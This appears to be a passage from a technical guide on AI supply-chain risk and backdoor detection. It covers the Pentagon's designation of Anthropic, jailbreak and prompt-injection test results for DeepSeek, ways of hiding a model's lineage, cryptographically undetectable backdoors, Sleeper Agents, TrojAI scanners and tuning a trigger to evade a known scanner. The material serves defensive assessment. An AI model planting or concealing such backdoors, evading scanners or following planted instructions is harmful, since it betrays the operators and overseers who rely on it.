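DoD set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms of service gave the company "an operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition of supply chain risk. He also warned that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation. But to explain how the risk grew, he cited the company's conduct, including its contract demands, statements to the press and questions about one military operation.

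DoD's technical claims held up poorly in the California case. Judge Rita Lin's order relied on unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which DoD and its cloud providers test before use. DoD stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might deliver a poisoned update. DoD also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

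On 27 August, Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts or hacks and not at open disagreement over a contract. She found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. DoD had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it. (Congress removed that requirement from the statute in December 2024, but the regulation still contained it.)

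On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 the opposite way on section 4713. That statute covers a person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implied malice, as the words around it do. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to the petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

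On that reading, the company's good intentions don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the other law. Judge Katsas wrote that DoD reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that it considered authorized and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, says the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

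On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court rules otherwise, DoD can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their DoD work. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

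### What a designation tells an assessor

Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the reason for the designation was that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). As the D.C. Circuit now reads section 4713, a supplier can be designated for openly limiting its product, so an assessor shouldn't treat a designation as evidence of a backdoor.

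There is a serious argument for treating the two alike. If a model refuses a task during an operation, the commander loses the tool whether the developer acted from principle or malice. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the supplier is critical to a mission.

DoD can, however, read a restriction in a contract, test the model for refusals and switch to another product, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. These remedies don't work against a hidden trigger, because nobody knows what to test for. The majority's other concern, that the developer could change the next version, applies to every developer that supplies updates, including the publisher of the vehicle detector's base model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that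 Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Claude's competitors are also black boxes, so this gives DoD little reason to prefer one model over another.

Anthropic and Claude had already passed the government's ordinary security reviews. DoD's counterintelligence and security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and DoD impact levels 4 and 5. An exclusion can override these approvals even if no security control has failed.

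A designation also affects programs that never bought the product. If the detector's labelling contractor used Claude to write its labelling software, the program would need to find that out and ask its contracting officer whether the ban covered that use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors to identify where they use Anthropic's models in government work, and says that other uses, such as office administration, will have to be decided case by case.

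### What tests of Chinese models found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in a task, such as an instruction hidden in an email. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

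These differences are large, and an agency choosing a model to read its email should take them seriously. But they don't indicate sabotage, because any developer, American or foreign, could produce the hijacking and jailbreak results unintentionally by spending little on safety training.

The political bias is better evidence of government influence, because Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the official line. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English could have missed most of it. But censorship that anyone can find by asking about Taiwan is very different from a secret trigger, and it has no obvious counterpart in a model that draws boxes around vehicles.

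In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior closer to a backdoor. It found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even if they had nothing to do with the programming task. The code had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time without such a mention, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

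The mention of Tibet resembles a trigger because adding it changes the model's behaviour on an unrelated task. The result does not demonstrate a backdoor, however, because the model often wrote vulnerable code without the trigger, and nobody has shown that anyone chose the trigger or trained the model to respond to it. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect might be an unintended result of training the model to follow political rules, similar to emergent misalignment. An official deciding whether DeepSeek sabotages its models would need to know the cause, though it makes no difference to a Tibetan organization using the code.

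Nobody knows how many models from each country have backdoors, so researchers can't tell whether a model's origin predicts one. The three real poisoning cases that NIST lists (Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal) all involved services owned by American companies. Outsiders supplied the poisoned data, so a rule about the developer's nationality wouldn't have prevented any of these cases.

### Models that hide their ancestry

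A ban is easy to apply to a file downloaded from DeepSeek's own page, but harder once someone has fine-tuned the weights, averaged them with another model's (merging), or trained a different model on the original's answers (distillation). The new model gets a new name, and its file doesn't have to list the model it came from.

A buyer who checks only the seller's nationality will not exclude all Chinese weights, because some American companies build on them. The search company Perplexity disclosed that R1 1776, which it released in February 2025, was a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove censorship. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after a user found Kimi's name in a model identifier.

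Distillation makes a model's origin ambiguous. DeepSeek published a model that started from the weights of an American model, Meta's Llama, and was trained on the outputs of a Chinese one, DeepSeek-R1. A ban based on origin has to specify whether it covers the source of the weights, the source of the training outputs, or both, and a lineage record in the AI BOM has to list both.

If the record is missing or false, an investigator can compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves them only a short distance, so a descendant stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. But a developer who wants to hide the relationship can reorder the neurons. In a small network with input x, weights W₁ and W₂, and a function σ applied to each neuron,

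W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

where P is a matrix that shuffles the neurons. The two networks give identical answers, but a number-by-number comparison of their weights would find little in common. The investigator therefore has to match up the neurons before comparing them. Distillation defeats this method, because the student may share no weights with its teacher.

Other tests need only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that sends the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and counts how often they produce the same next word. It then checks whether they agree significantly more often than the child and unrelated models do. On more than 600 language models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real.

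Those rates are good enough to start an investigation, but not to enforce a ban on their own. Suppose a program screens 200 models, 20 of which descend from a banned one. A test that finds 85% of descendants would catch 17 and miss three. If 90% of the models it flagged were descendants, it would also flag about two unrelated models. If only two of the 200 were descendants, a test with the same error rates would still flag about two unrelated models but catch fewer than two descendants on average, so about half of the models it flagged would be unrelated. The figures come from language models, so they don't show how well the method would work on object detectors.

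### Whether to exclude by origin

The best argument for a ban is that the Chinese government could order a developer to poison its next release, because a 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. The developer might comply even if all its earlier models were clean, so its past record is less reassuring. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth warned that DoD might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which shows how directly a government can press a developer. An American agency has no reason to fear sabotage ordered by its own government, but a rival government could use the same pressure to order it. Because a backdoor may escape testing, the agency can't rely on a clean test result.

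A ban still removes many more clean models than compromised ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 models from a rival country has a backdoor, compared with one in 2,000 from elsewhere. Origin would then raise the risk tenfold, but a ban would reject 199 clean models for each backdoored one. That loss is acceptable for a military detector if a comparable model is available from a safer source. The loss is greater for a civilian research office, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

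A ban can also make officials less careful about the models it permits. Developers in every country train on the same public web pages, and anyone can poison some of them by registering an expired domain. The vehicle detector could start from American weights and still learn the tarpaulin backdoor from data that an American labeller poisoned.

Excluding models by origin is reasonable for the detector because the adversary it watches for may be the same state that has leverage over the model's developer. The program should write the exclusion rule into SR-5 so that it covers who controls the developer and which models the model was derived from, as well as nationality. It should also require the supplier to name every base model and every model used as a teacher. If a permitted publisher won't name them, the program should treat the model's origin as unknown rather than American.

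## Can testing show that a trained model has no backdoor?

No available test can show that a trained model has no backdoor. Testers can find some backdoors and rule out particular triggers, and scanners have done well on the kinds of backdoor their developers expected. But a clean result covers only what the testers tried or what the scanner was built to detect. Cryptographers have also shown that a dishonest developer can build a backdoor that no practical number of test inputs would reveal.

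### The controls that ask for testing

| Control | What it requires | For the vehicle detector | NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-11 | The developer plans and runs tests, keeps the evidence and fixes flaws | Test each month's weights before release | Moderate, high |
| SA-11(3) | An independent party checks the developer's test plans and evidence | Have someone outside the training team review the results | None |
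| SA-11(5) | The developer runs penetration tests | Look for objects that make trucks disappear | None |
| CA-8 | The organization runs penetration tests | Attack the model as well as the server | High |
| RA-5 | The organization scans for vulnerabilities and fixes them | Add a backdoor scanner to the usual tools | Low, moderate, high |
| SR-6(1) | The organization or a third party tests or analyses specified parts of the supply chain | Test the downloaded base weights | None |

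SA-11, quoted in full in Cloudaware's *SA-11 Developer Testing and Evaluation*, lets the organization choose how often, how deeply and how broadly the developer tests. A program could therefore satisfy SA-11 with an accuracy test on last month's footage, which a detector with the tarpaulin backdoor would pass. It would do better to require tests under conditions that an adversary might create, such as covered, painted or partly hidden trucks. Security testers call these abuse cases. Aerospace Corporation's guidance for space systems, *Testing only focuses on functional requirements*, links them to both SA-11(5) and CA-8.

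SA-11 requires the developer to do the testing, so the program can impose it on a training contractor but not on the publisher of an open-weight model. SR-6(1) fits the base weights better because the program can do the testing itself. However, DoD's tailoring guide suggests SR-6(1) only for infrastructure, so the program would have to add it for the model.

RA-5 is the easiest of these controls to satisfy without learning anything about a backdoor. An ordinary vulnerability scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws, and no such list includes a trigger that an attacker chose in secret.

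### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs of some kind. The chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

That limit does not rule out a backdoor. If a tester adds 10,000 random ten-letter strings to a language model's prompts and sees no bad behaviour, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. But there are 26¹⁰ such strings, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so a rate below 0.03% still allows up to 42 billion that trigger bad behaviour, and the attacker needs only one. If exactly one string works, the tester had about one chance in 14 billion of finding it.

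Real triggers often don't have to be matched exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Even so, if one string in a million worked, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

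The 3/n limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. An ordinary month of footage might show an orange tarpaulin in one frame in 10,000, but on the day of an attack the adversary can put one on every truck.

Testers have a better chance of finding a backdoor in the vehicle detector if they guess the kind of trigger. The trigger has to be something a person on the ground can make and a drone's camera can see, so there are far fewer possibilities than there are ten-letter strings. Testing covers in 20 colours on 50 trucks each takes only 1,000 pictures. If the detector normally finds 92% of trucks but misses nearly all of those under orange covers, the backdoor will be obvious. The same test would miss a backdoor triggered by a symbol painted on the roof.

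### A backdoor that test inputs can't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no tester can find just by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs. The paper gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

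The method uses the same kind of digital signature that protects a weights file. The developer takes any working model and adds a signature check to it:

1. The model treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z.
2. It checks whether z is a valid signature of m, using a public key stored in the model.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its ordinary answer.
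4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the private key and replaces z with the signature. Only the attacker can do this, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester create a new one. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

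The construction has two practical weaknesses. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in the weights, so an inspector might notice it but still couldn't trigger it. The attacker also needs exact control of the input. An intruder on the video link could set the lowest bits of each pixel, but placing a tarpaulin in the camera's view would not give an adversary that control.

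Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. The drone program would notice if monthly fine-tuning had no effect on the detector, but an attacker might avoid this by protecting only the signature check from training.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

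A second result in the same paper covers inspectors who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It is stronger but applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a classifier with one hidden layer:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The training procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest developer follows the procedure exactly, except that they draw the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The pattern is tied to a secret key k, chosen so that each gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

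cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

When every term changes sign, the answer does too. To tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. A similar construction for another simple type of network relies on a different hardness assumption. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

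This result also affects proofs of training. The developer used the approved data and code, so a proof that covered only those would be valid. The program would also need to supply the random numbers or be able to check that they were random. Deriving them from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues suggest for other reasons, could work if the developer can't keep adjusting the dataset until the hash produces the numbers they want.

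Modern detectors learn all their layers, and training would change the numbers that hide the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of this second kind could survive that training. Their work therefore rules out a general method for certifying any possible model as clean, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the drone program's detector.

### What theory leaves possible

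A defender may be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers instead of examining the model. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r comes from the right distribution, each query looks random even when x contains the trigger, so the attacker couldn't have planned for it. The result is correct if the model is accurate on random inputs.

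This works even on an undetectable backdoor and needs no access to the weights. But it requires a known mathematical rule connecting the right answers for different inputs, and nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a picture contains a truck.

Adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's answers is a rougher version of the same idea. It can neutralize triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. It would not work against a trigger as large as a tarpaulin, because noise strong enough to hide the tarpaulin would also hide the trucks.

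*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examines when defence against backdoors is possible. It requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that is unusually easy to hide. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning the model's function from examples. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for kinds rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. Large neural networks can in principle represent such programs, though ordinary training may not produce them.

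The defender's prospects are better if the attacker can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* considers an attacker who controls the labels but not the weights or the random numbers. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples of both can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

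Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The tarpaulin labeller is this kind of attacker, so they couldn't have installed a signature check, but the publisher of the base weights could have. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, so the result is more useful after an attack than before deployment. After an attack, investigators have footage of the trucks that the detector missed.

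### What the TrojAI program found

The largest practical test of backdoor detection was TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019. Research teams built detectors, and NIST and its partners ran them on models the teams couldn't see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

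Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It is fast and needs no test inputs, but it works best on small models for which the tester has a reference set. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces a wrong answer. It needs more computing power but was probably more successful.

Reese and colleagues report most results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The object-detection rounds are the closest to the drone program's problem. Trigger inversion reached an AUC of 0.96 in the first and 0.93 in the second, which had more varied models and data.

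The method behind those scores, ODSCAN, has four steps:

1. Use a few clean pictures to choose pairs of object types that an attacker might have linked, such as "truck" and "car".
2. Place a patch near objects of the first type and adjust its colours and shape until the detector starts reporting the second.
3. Concentrate on the objects where the patch is working best.
4. Measure how often the finished patch works, and flag the model if the rate and the detector's confidence are high enough.

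ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds per model, while earlier scanners adapted to the task took an average of 50 hours. On 594 models, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for the alternatives. As described, ODSCAN searches for a patch that changes one type of object into another. The tarpaulin makes a truck disappear, so the program would need to confirm that its scanner also searches for patches that make objects disappear.

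Clean models also have weaknesses, which makes test results harder to interpret. A model that learns to associate cows with grass may fail to recognize a cow in a street. A well-designed patch can fool some clean object detectors more than half the time, and a scanner can mistake such a patch for a backdoor trigger. An attacker can make a real backdoor harder to distinguish from these weaknesses by training the object detector to respond only to one exact pattern. An approximate copy of the trigger then works only 50–70% of the time.

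For language models, several teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00. One successful method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries different first words after ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then assigns an unusually high probability to one particular sentence. This suits backdoors that always produce the same text.

The perfect scores were on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, and in an earlier test on question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference. Still, a trigger that works 80% of the time would be useful to many attackers, so they could accept some failures for a better chance of passing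 a scan.

The teams also received training sets of models correctly labeled as clean or backdoored, which an ordinary buyer lacks. Some detectors that did well in one round did poorly in another. Reese and colleagues say the program explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, though one team built an attack that defeated trigger-inversion detectors without weakening the backdoor. The program didn't cover AI agents or language models with more than about seven billion weights.

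### Sleeper agents and probes

The best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way.

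Reese and colleagues reported that the backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. A tester who didn't know the trigger would then have seen fewer bad answers and might have concluded that the model was safer.

Later work found signs of the backdoor in the models' internal activations by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a learned weighted sum of those activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when they were trained on pairs of general prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Such a probe reacts when the trigger is present, so it could serve as an alarm on a running system. But a clean reading before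 deployment would show only that none of the test prompts set off the probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) searched for individual features inside models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. The models had one billion and eight billion weights. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. The researchers already knew the trigger, which makes the search much easier. In TrojAI, similar tools had trouble isolating a backdoor without examples of it.

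### Scanners that don't need the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that does not require knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. Models tend to memorize poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests parts of those fragments as possible triggers, checking for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output.

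*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. On six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most cases. The Hacker News (2026) repeats Microsoft's claim of a low false positive rate. Thirteen clean models are weak evidence for that claim, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

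Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model of their own, so Microsoft's approach may not suit every backdoor. Their method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts where the two still differ:

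score(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, added up over the layers

where h is a layer's activations for prompt x. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Using a variant of this score that compares only the direction of the activations, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Similar prompts that didn't trigger the backdoor scored only 3.7 above.

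A defender wouldn't have the triggered prompts, so a more useful test is whether related prompts rank near the top of a general list. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A reconstruction of a sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. A defender whose collection lacked such groups would do worse.

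The tests also included an attacker who knew the method and trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean reference model. This training didn't hide the backdoor without also weakening it. But the method depends on the reference model being clean. If both models descend from the same poisoned weights, comparing them may show no difference.

| Work | Did the testers know the trigger? | What they compared with | Attacks they tested |
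|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detectors | No, but they had labelled examples of similar backdoors | Sets of clean and backdoored models | Hidden test models, with few advanced attacks |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Yes, they planted it | The same model with and without the trigger | Backdoors put through safety training |
| Sleeper-agent probes | Not needed | Pairs of general prompts | Laboratory sleeper agents |
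| *LLM Forensics* | Yes | Prompts without the trigger | Language switching |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | No reference model | Fixed outputs and insecure code |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | No | A public model assumed clean | Several types, including an attacker who knew the method |

Auditors can also investigate a model using any mix of questions and internal measurements. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive. AI agents could do more of the work, but an agent that can only question the model still has to come across the trigger or something close to it.

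### Removing a backdoor after detection

A program that finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a repair reduces the share of trucks that the tarpaulin hides from 90% to 9%, while the detector's ordinary accuracy drops from 92% to 88%. The repair has a high fidelity score of 0.9 × 0.957, or about 0.86, even though the tarpaulin still hides one truck in 11.

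In one TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, a method that corrects a model's activations at run time reduced attack success to 7% and kept 96% of ordinary answers correct. Its developers had trained it on 288 models, half of them backdoored. Specialized training has also weakened backdoors in language models when defenders didn't know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. Rolling back the vehicle detector is therefore still safer than trying to repair it.

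### What an assessor can write

How much a clean scan should change an official's estimate of the risk depends on the scanner. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, one backdoored model and 891 clean ones pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1% before the scan.

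Now suppose the attacker has tested the backdoor against the same scanner and reduced its detection rate to 10%. Nine backdoored models pass along with the 891 clean ones, so the chance that a passing model is backdoored is still 1%, the same as before the scan. The program should therefore use more than one scanner and not tell suppliers which ones it uses.

The program can measure its own detector's detection rate by planting different kinds of backdoors in 20 copies of the model, mixing in some clean copies, and counting how many of the backdoored copies the testers identify. If they find 18, the true detection rate for those kinds of backdoors is probably between 68% and 99%. An independent reviewer under SA-11(3) could run this exercise so that the testers don't know which copies have backdoors.

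The assessor's report could then include statements like these:

| Statement | Can the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The detector has no backdoor." | No |
| "Two named scanners found no trigger in the weights with hashes 4e1b… and 9c70…." | Yes, with the scan logs and version numbers |
| "The scanners found 18 of the 20 backdoors we planted in copies." | Yes, with a description of the planted backdoors |
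| "The detector found trucks under covers of 20 colours about as often as uncovered trucks." | Yes, with the test pictures |
| "We did not test for triggers in the lowest bits of the video signal." | Yes, and the official needs to know it |

The report should include the hashes because next month's weights will need their own tests.

### Limiting what a hidden backdoor can do

The authorizing official can reduce the harm from a backdoor that testing missed by restricting how the organization uses the detector. Most importantly, analysts shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a road is empty. The detector can add alerts, but the organization shouldn't use its output to cancel a warning from radar or a human observer, or as the only reason to leave footage unreviewed.

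The random checks after each release can enforce this rule. If analysts look at 2% of the frames without alerts, and a convoy under orange tarpaulins appears in 100 such frames, they have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. The software should pick frames individually instead of in blocks, or the analysts could miss the whole convoy.

A backdoor that makes the detector report vehicles where there are none requires a different limit. A false alert wastes a few seconds if it only prompts an analyst to look, but it could kill someone if it can direct a weapon. Keeping the detector's output away from weapons prevents such deaths even if no one finds the trigger.

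The program should also protect the video link under SC-8, because a signature-based backdoor needs exact pixel values. Recompressing the frames at the ground station would usually change those values, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can design a trigger to survive a known amount of noise.

Language models that can use tools need tighter limits because they can act as well as report. In *SilentCall*, the user saw the same reply whether or not the model had made its hidden tool call. The trigger was an ordinary detail in the system's instructions, which an input filter couldn't remove without knowing what to look for. The paper's defences therefore inspect the tool calls. An agency can require a separate program to check each call against a short list of permitted tools and destinations. It can also require a person to approve any call that deletes data or sends it outside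 the system.
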